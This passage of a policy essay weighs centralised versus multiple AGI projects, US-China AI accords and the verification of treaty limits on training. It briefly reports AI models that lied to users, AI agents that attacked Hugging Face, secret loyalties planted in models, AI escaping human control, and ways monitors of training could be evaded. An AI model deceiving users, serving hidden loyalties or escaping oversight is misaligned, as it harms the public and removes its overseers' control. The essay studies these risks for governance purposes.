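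Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would change if a single project replaced the several that American companies run now. They use "single project" to mean that only one organisation does pretraining. A group of tightly regulated labs doesn't qualify, even if each needs permission for its largest runs.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could protect it more easily. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it sooner and harder. It might also employ more people, any of whom a spy could approach. A reply defending the essay in its forum discussion, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, gives the hypothetical example of three labs with 100 staff each becoming a crash programme with 1,000. The Manhattan Project, which built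 the atomic bomb during the Second World War, had military guards and secret towns, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its designs to Moscow.

Critics in the same discussion object that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One gives an example in which a thief has a 50% chance of success against a single project. Against three labs, the thief must divide its effort, so its chance falls to 33% at each, but its chance of success against at least one is $1 - 0.67^3$, or 70%. Each lab would have to limit the thief's chance to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project.

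This calculation treats the three attempts as independent and every theft as equally harmful. If the government protected all the labs in the same way, their defences would tend to hold or fail together, which would lower the 70%. A thief would also gain less by stealing from the weakest lab if that lab's models were behind the others.

The essay's defenders replied that several labs need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single one would be. They expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to level four, and maybe five, of a five-level security scale, though nobody has shown that it can. Hadshar and Davidson's more limited conclusion seems right to me. They argue that a single project would do more to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger reason to try.

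### Would it race less?

Amodei's estimates of the labs' leads suggest that a leading lab can now pause for only a few months before an American rival catches up, whereas a merged project could pause for up to six or even 12 months before a Chinese rival did. Pooling the country's chips might lengthen the lead.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the extra time would last. China could respond by merging its own labs, or try to slow America down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had set up a project to beat China would also find it hard to stop the work when stopping mattered most. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and two co-authors warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan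 Project for AGI'*. China might not believe Washington if it presented a merger as a safety measure, since Chinese state media distrusted even Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Whether merging the labs would be safer also depends on what they would do otherwise. Hadshar and Davidson think that regulation could restrain them and that competition sometimes raises standards. The pauses of 2026 slightly support this view, since two competing labs slowed down without a merger, though only for weeks at a time.

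One critic in the forum discussion compares building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disasters, so every additional project is another draw. If each project carries an independent 5% risk of producing a system that escapes control, the chance of at least one such system is 5% with one project, about 10% with two and 26% with six. The critic also argues that a safe system built a few months earlier might not help much, because destroying is easier than protecting.

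The reply was that one good lab might make the others safer, either by finding a reliable way to control AI and sharing it, or by demonstrating that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, which would frighten everyone into more caution. Closing all the labs but one might close the lab that would have done this. The critic thought a shared solution would be 75% likely to reduce the danger meaningfully, but doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors.

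The critic later lost some faith in consumer pressure, because companies had released models that lied to their users and customers had kept using them. A defender of the essay, apparently one of its authors, had also grown more worried about racing, and wrote that two projects were probably better than one and probably better than six. The urn arithmetic supports this compromise. Going from six projects to two lowers the risk by almost 17 percentage points, while going from two to one lowers it by less than five and removes the only rival able to expose abuses.

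One commenter counted bureaucracy, usually an objection to a government-led project, as an advantage because a slow project would leave more time for safety research. The reply from the essay's side was that red tape also reduces competence, including at safety work. The discussion's two historical examples don't settle whether a government-led project would be slow, and neither is much like merging companies that already lead the world. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the bomb because hardly anyone in the West had been working on it before. Research on fusion power slowed after one expensive reactor design received most of the government funding, though another commenter blamed the materials of the time.

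### Who would hold the power?

A coup normally needs soldiers to follow the plotters and officials to keep working for them, and either group can refuse. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that AGI could automate much of policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military power. Whoever commanded such a system would need far fewer willing followers.

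Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would make this easier. No competitor would push the project to sell its best models, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. They might also give the models secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies to serve the developers or a small group. A single project would have no rival lab whose experts had the skill and motive to expose such a loyalty. Because a president has limited time, the government would also be much more closely involved in one project than in several. Hadshar and Davidson concede that competition can also help a plotter, since a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

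They conclude, with little confidence, that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this danger. But they put the chance of doom from AI escaping human control below 10%. A reader who puts it at 50% would have much more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for fewer chances of such an escape. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralised power, grants that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

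Leaving AI to companies doesn't necessarily keep power dispersed. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes a company whose lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in ability during an intelligence explosion. The police and the army might depend on the company's AI to defend them against that same AI. Or the company might sell nothing and use its AI to design its own weapons.

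No lab was anywhere near this position in June 2026, when Anthropic obeyed a letter from the Commerce Department within hours. Cotra's scenario also depends on the government not stepping in while it still can.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues on democratic grounds for a government-led project. It assumes that the first project to build AGI might gain enough power to govern the world in practice. Company boards were not designed to hold political power. A company's AI might obey the chief executive, or at best the largest shareholders, whereas governments have legitimacy and some experience of restraining rulers. If the US government would step in anyway, it would be better to prepare than to take over in haste. The note favours a project shared by several democracies, so that the others could resist if one of them turned authoritarian.

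But according to the same note, a private company is the least likely of the candidates to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force and can take the company over. A government-led project would have a better claim to power than a company, but it could abuse that power more easily because it would face no such check at home.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee public oversight either. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A secret AGI project might be just as hard for voters to control.

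### Public agency, private company or something between

Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. The government would run the research as national laboratories overseen by Congress, and the data centres as utilities. The public would get models that don't serve advertisers, and the labs would stop duplicating each other's training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

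The condition for this plan has not been met. Schneier and Sanders wrote in August, before Anthropic's successful listing. The agency they describe would also stop pursuing AGI and make useful products instead. That might suit the public very well, but it would do little about a rival in China or elsewhere that kept pursuing AGI.

A government-led project would pay researchers civil-service salaries and let dissatisfied staff leave, and many probably would. Participants in the forecasting workshop thought talent was the main thing government labs lacked. One warned that employees might resign in protest if the state nationalised their company. A project that excluded foreigners for security reasons would lose still more people.

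Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argues for public ownership in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) because he thinks a few oligarchs control a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, think the companies make something too useful to lose. Ackerman calls the issue a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying their owners. That would be very hard to do lawfully, because the Constitution requires compensation. He also objects that the bill Anthropic was promoting would let regulators block a model only if the harm passed a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. He treats the threshold as permission to cause any lesser harm, which goes too far, since a company would still be liable for smaller harms, but it's fair to ask why a developer should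 help choose the number.

Thierer rejects every version of government control, including shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He argues that market competition shows which ideas work, while officials who own part of the industry have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. His argument is most persuasive for ordinary AI products and less so for someone who fears that competition is moving too fast for safety, because that person might welcome some of the slowdown he warns about.

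Thierer's case is stronger on who gets the profits. The public can share in AI's gains through broad taxes, which the state can collect without owning a lab or directing its training. Sharing those gains is the weakest argument for a government-led project, because it supports taxation at least as well.

Bostrom proposes a compromise he calls open global investment. One or more AGI companies would remain private, under government safety rules, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. Some shares would carry more votes than others. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, and the company would place some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys that the data centres needed to keep running, so that enough of these governments acting together could shut the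 data centres down if the US government broke its promise.

The aim is to give powerful people, including those in rival countries, a financial interest in leaving the company alone. A Chinese investor who owns shares in the winning company has a little less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. A project that all Americans owned equally and no foreigners owned would score 0.96.

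The difference is small, and it concerns ownership more than control. In Bostrom's example, founders could hold shares with 1,000 votes each, while ordinary buyers' shares carried one. He admits that rivals would probably continue with their own projects, since the US government could still refuse to sell them the best models. The largest obstacle is trust, because after the June letter a foreign investor would need very strong guarantees before relying on a promise of non-interference. Stronger guarantees would also make it harder for the government to take over a company that had become as dangerous as the one Cotra describes.

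Still, the world has moved slightly towards Bostrom's model. Anthropic was privately held when he wrote, and now anyone with access to the American stock market can buy shares in it.

### Which safeguards answer which objection?

Hadshar and Davidson think that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea, but lists seven features that would make one less dangerous.

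The most detailed of them concerns the reporting of bad news. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Labs' own policies in 2025 required new tests after computing power, counting gains from better algorithms, had increased twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for pausing, to give leaders time to think. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US intelligence system that gives urgent warnings priority over other messages. In its first year, that system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

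| Objection | Proposed safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders ignore the danger | Agreed limits that trigger a pause, and proof of safety before each new stage | People in a hurry may set the limits too high |
| Staff are afraid to speak | A channel for dissent, with a representative to keep the person anonymous | Few people may know the secret, so the source may be obvious |
| A small group seizes control | A board with legal power over new training runs, and checks for secret loyalties | The board needs someone to enforce its decisions |
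| The public loses access to AI | The project trains and tests models, and companies adapt and sell them | The government can reverse the policy |
| China feels threatened | A diplomatic unit, and technology for checking future agreements | Beijing has to believe the assurances |

None of the seven features is meant to reduce bureaucracy or the loss of talent, and several would add paperwork. The features deal best with accidents, because a leader who wants to avoid a disaster will welcome early warnings and a clear procedure for stopping.

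They offer less protection against a leader who wants to abuse the system. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and they have seen no convincing answer. Congress could give a board the legal right to say no, but a president with an army of obedient machines might ignore it. Cotra would require developers to train models to obey the law over their own company, and would have outside inspectors confirm it. The equivalent in a government-led project would be a model that refused an unlawful order from the president. Officials may resist building such a model, since the Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested partly on Claude's refusal of some tasks from government users.

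Sharing the technology is a stronger check, because it leaves other people with the means to resist. Under one of Hadshar and Davidson's designs, the central project would do only pretraining and safety tests, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. Cotra would go further and make AI companies sell any model they use internally. A lab with a dangerous model would then have to either sell it to everyone or stop using it. Both proposals weaken the security argument for a single project, because thieves could also steal the weights from any company that receives a copy.

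## What have the great powers agreed, and what more could they?

A country that merged its labs into one careful project would still face foreign projects it didn't control. An agreement between states could restrain those too. By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The United States also claimed that the two countries had an understanding that people must take part in major military decisions. They had announced no limit on how capable an AI system either country may build.

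### Six kinds of accord

Possible accords differ mainly in how much the parties have to give up.

| Accord | What it could prevent | What each party gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Retaliation for an accident that looks like an attack | Some secrecy about its failures |
| Human control of military decisions | A machine starting or widening a war | Some speed in battle |
| Shared red lines | The worst uses, such as help with biological weapons | A few acts it may not want to commit anyway |
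| Inspection agency | Hidden breaches of safety standards | The privacy of its labs and data centres |
| Limits on training | A capability jump before anyone is ready | Its lead, or its chance to catch up |
| Joint project | A race between national projects | Its own frontier programme |

Red lines are acts that every party promises never to commit or allow. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five, including AI copying or improving itself without human approval. A campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss.

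Limits on training are harder to negotiate, because no limit treats both sides equally. A halt to frontier training in both countries would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. If each country could instead train up to the current American level, China might catch up within a year while American labs waited, based on Amodei's estimate of the American lead.

### An alert channel with few public rules

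Earlier talks had produced little. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the commitment.

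The incident channel came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Both governments announced it and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits would meet by November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

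Suppose the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Beijing would have had to guess whether the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick call from Washington might have prevented retaliation. But it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

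The channel also depends on domestic rules, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that a lab hasn't disclosed. Trump's task force is still considering whether to make labs report breaches to the federal government. Even a good channel fails if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

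### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, VOA reported.

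The Chinese account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. These accounts are compatible with Bessent's, but they don't confirm that Xi accepted a rule about military operations.

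One side's account of an agreement may be unreliable. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), the White House claimed agreement on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons after the leaders' summit in Beijing in May, but Chinese statements did not affirm this. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. She called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

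Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the terms are vague. Bessent did not define a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds is arguably "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines if there are no clear limits. The United States is also moving towards giving machines more autonomy. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

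An oral understanding reached at a summit also doesn't change American law. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. A binding treaty could make some of those weapons unlawful.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration covering nuclear war, fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and immunity for state officials. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the points of agreement.

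Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The summit's themes include new technologies but also deregulation, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026), a Romanian report. Neither government had announced a written AI agreement for the leaders to sign there.

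### Shared fears and unequal positions

The best reason to expect more cooperation is that some dangers threaten both countries, whichever is ahead. Neither government gains if a model escapes its developer's control, a terrorist group uses one to make a pathogen, or an accident disables a payment system that both economies depend on. The two governments could agree to guard against such dangers even if they dislike each other, as long as each thinks the other is also afraid. After the May summit, a governance centre at Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

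Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, was less hopeful. He told Bloomberg in November that summit diplomacy was unlikely to change the relationship much, because America had already chosen strategic competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent says that American labs must stay ahead because Chinese models are used in cyberattacks, and that accusation will make it hard for his government to treat China as a partner in safety.

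Trump's position on regulating AI has varied. He has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. But after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports, though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The two statements are consistent if he would accept a deal with Xi but not a global agency that could overrule him. That would allow alerts, military promises and perhaps red lines, but probably not limits on training.

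China has consistently rejected three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than America's and Russia's (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A country that is behind in AI could make the same argument against a cap on training.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines onwards. Inspectors would enter every country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

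Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. Under his plan, America would disarm before it knew whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its programme while America kept its bombs for an unspecified time. A UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

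Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, so he could expect to catch up without conceding anything. Chinese leaders may make a similar calculation if they believe they can copy or steal American models. An accord would repeat Baruch's offer if it let inspectors into Chinese data centres while American labs kept training, or Gromyko's if it made American labs stop before anyone could inspect China.

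Two differences make an agreement on AI more promising than one on nuclear weapons was. A government that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, a risk Stalin didn't face with a Soviet bomb. The American lead in AI is also only months, compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs, and a shorter lead makes it easier to find terms that treat both sides equally.

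The nuclear powers later reached agreements, starting with modest ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. The 2026 incident channel resembles the hotline, but the leaders created it without a comparable crisis. Liao expects that AI errors will keep killing people until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider".

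### An agency, a laboratory or a single winner

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, as The Information first reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Under the one he reportedly prefers, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would enforce safety standards. It would inspect systems and track their compute and energy use, according to Inc. Russia, and it would need China's cooperation.

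Altman called the second proposal the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The main labs would merge or work under one organisation, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that would supply models to the participating countries. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", one company uses self-improving AI to get so far ahead that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning its rivals' AI chips. Altman called this plan "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. The name is a little unfair, since the safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky campaigns for an international halt.

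OpenAI wants to choose a position within a year, but Altman also told staff that it must not fall behind competitors. He is therefore asking for an outside authority to impose a restraint that he doesn't think his company can adopt alone. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

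The IAEA is a weaker model for an AI agency than its reputation suggests. It opened in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. Its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them, and the five officially recognised nuclear powers need not open their weapons programmes to them. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries with the most advanced systems. The IAEA also can't punish violators itself. It refers serious cases to the Security Council, where America and China could each veto a penalty.

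CERN has a different weakness as a model for AI, because its members remained free to run other accelerators. European governments founded it in 1954 to do research that few of them could afford alone. An AI laboratory on the same terms might produce good safety research, but it would add another competitor to the race unless its members also closed or restricted their own frontier projects.

### A joint project led by Washington

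Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours modelling such a project on Intelsat, the organisation that eleven countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States had the most influence at first. They replaced the early rules with permanent ones in the 1970s. Forethought thinks the United States might accept a similar bargain for AGI, and the paper includes a draft treaty.

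The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. With no rival close behind, the project could pause for months during an intelligence explosion. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and could switch off the project's data centres, making it harder for an American president to take sole control of the system. Forethought expects partners to demand such checks because each would fear domination by the others.

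The voting rules are less reassuring, because the United States would hold 52% of the shares and could settle ordinary questions alone. The other founders would hold 15% together, and everyone else 33%. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, which the United States and the other founders could just reach with their combined 67%. But companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, and their shares would carry no vote. If they bought 22%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. The only remaining check would be a rule that six of the nine founders must also agree to major decisions.

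For China, this is close to Baruch's offer. China could join and buy shares, but it would have to give up independent frontier training and accept American control of the project. If it trained a large model without permission, members would cut it off from all AI-related trade. Chinese leaders who believed they were only months behind would have little reason to accept. Forethought concedes that its design underrepresents most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would settle for less influence.

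The United States would also have to share its best technology, put half of the computing power abroad and let eight other governments switch it off. Forethought admits that Washington might refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. In return, America would get foreign money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The money matters less now that a lab can raise so much on the stock market. The case therefore depends more on the chips and on whether American leaders believe an intelligence explosion is near, though Forethought thinks they probably won't believe it.

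The proposal's author has become less sure of it since writing the first version. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion will be fairly mild, and that companies will work out how to control AI because customers demand it. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. A monopoly would also be more bureaucratic than well-regulated private labs and would concentrate power more. Forethought still tentatively favours the project, and thinks it worth planning in detail in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to pursue it.

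### What can everyone else do?

The European Union's main asset is a market of about 450 million people. The Commission can use the AI Act to keep a dangerous model out of that market, but it can't stop an American or Chinese lab from training the model or using it internally. European countries have drafted a binding convention on AI through the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights body. The convention opened for signature in 2024, but states don't have to apply it to national security, where a race between great powers would take place.

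Britain can contribute expertise and bring governments together. Its AI Security Institute has tested leading models before their release, though labs take part voluntarily. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the joint statement.

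Almost every country belongs to the United Nations, so its rules would have the widest reach, but it has the least power to enforce them on America and China. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, neither of which can give orders. Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons must be banned, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai, but Trump is unlikely to join it.

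Countries in the chip supply chain have the most leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and German, Japanese and South Korean firms supply optics, materials and memory. Forethought suggests that these countries could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States, or to sell to China instead, unless Washington shared control of AGI. They could also build a rival lab together, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing.

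Such threats would be risky for countries that rely on American military protection. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some say over who may buy them. A cut-off would also act slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working. A lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion might complete it before running short of chips. Middle powers would therefore have to use their influence well before a jump in capability, when few governments are frightened enough to take the risk.

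## Could an agreement be checked and enforced?

A country that stops training stronger models loses its lead if its rival secretly carries on. Before accepting a limit on training, Washington or Beijing would want verification, meaning ways to check that the other side was complying, and some means of responding if it wasn't. These problems are easier to judge with a specific text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty from MIRI, which favours a halt. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, but they concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

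### What MIRI's draft would forbid

The draft limits training by the number of operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs while training a model.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to $10^{22}$ operations | Allowed without a report |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
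| Training with more than $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than $10^{23}$ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are low. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with even a tenth of that many operations. The FRONTIER Act before Congress covers only developers that use $10^{26}$ operations.

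Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster this size could break the ban, but only very slowly.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let people build stronger models with a permitted amount of compute. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on specialised uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

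A council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips and coordinate inspections.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors could count future chips more easily than existing ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and three companies make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few plants could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, because inspectors would also need access to Chinese plants.

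Chips already sold are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner, but it matched only 15% of them to specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with police powers could do much better. But missing even 1% of the stock would matter. That is about 200,000 chips, which could complete $10^{26}$ operations in about six days if they were as fast as H100s and ran together. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

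Large data centres can be recognised in satellite images by their cooling equipment and power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that can be detected reliably at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with about 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's $10^{24}$ limit in 12 days. Electricity records can help to find smaller sites, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Because aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power to data centres, Scher and colleagues suggest visiting them to check that they haven't been converted.

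In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train a single model across several small sites.

A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. Under the draft, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search vehicles that leave in the meantime. Server racks and cooling equipment are hard to disguise once someone is inside the building.

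A serious weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites, the sites that matter most. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it. Even under that rule, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

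### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors find a data centre, they need to know whether it is running an old model or training a new one. The operator could declare all its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it to see whether the results matched. They would then check that the declared work accounted for nearly all the available computing time, leaving too little for a banned training run. The repeat runs need a computer that both sides trust to keep their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

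*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short code, or hash, for all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic.

Inspectors could also measure the chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to one chip's power supply, recorded the chip doing permitted work, and flagged any later activity that looked different. The method caught nearly all the hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if an operator secretly trained a model during the first recording, the monitor could miss later training and raise no alarm. The test used a single chip and a small model, so it doesn't show that the method would work in a data centre with thousands of chips.

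A cruder option is to connect chips with slow cables. Chips need to exchange much more data to train a model than to answer users' questions, so slow connections would hinder training while still allowing the chips to answer questions.

| Method | What it can detect | How intrusive it is | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Needs access to a few plants and to sales records | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones |
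| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | Slightly | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspections | Chips at a known or suspected site | Very | Yes, if governments allow access |
| Sensors, network recording and repeat runs | Banned work on known chips | Depends on how well they protect secrets | Mostly prototypes and proposals |
| Security features inside chips | Where chips are and what they do | Could replace many visits | Probably two to five years away |
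| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, training and research | Very, for the people involved | Yes, but their success is uncertain |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner but are less independent than they look, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblowing.

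When inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for, the draft requires the operator to switch them off. This fallback is reliable but would also stop useful work, so better monitoring would make the agreement much easier to keep.

### Why research is harder to police

Work on better algorithms may be harder to monitor than large training runs, because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers rather than thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building to put them in. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview those people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But the next important idea could come from any of the about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

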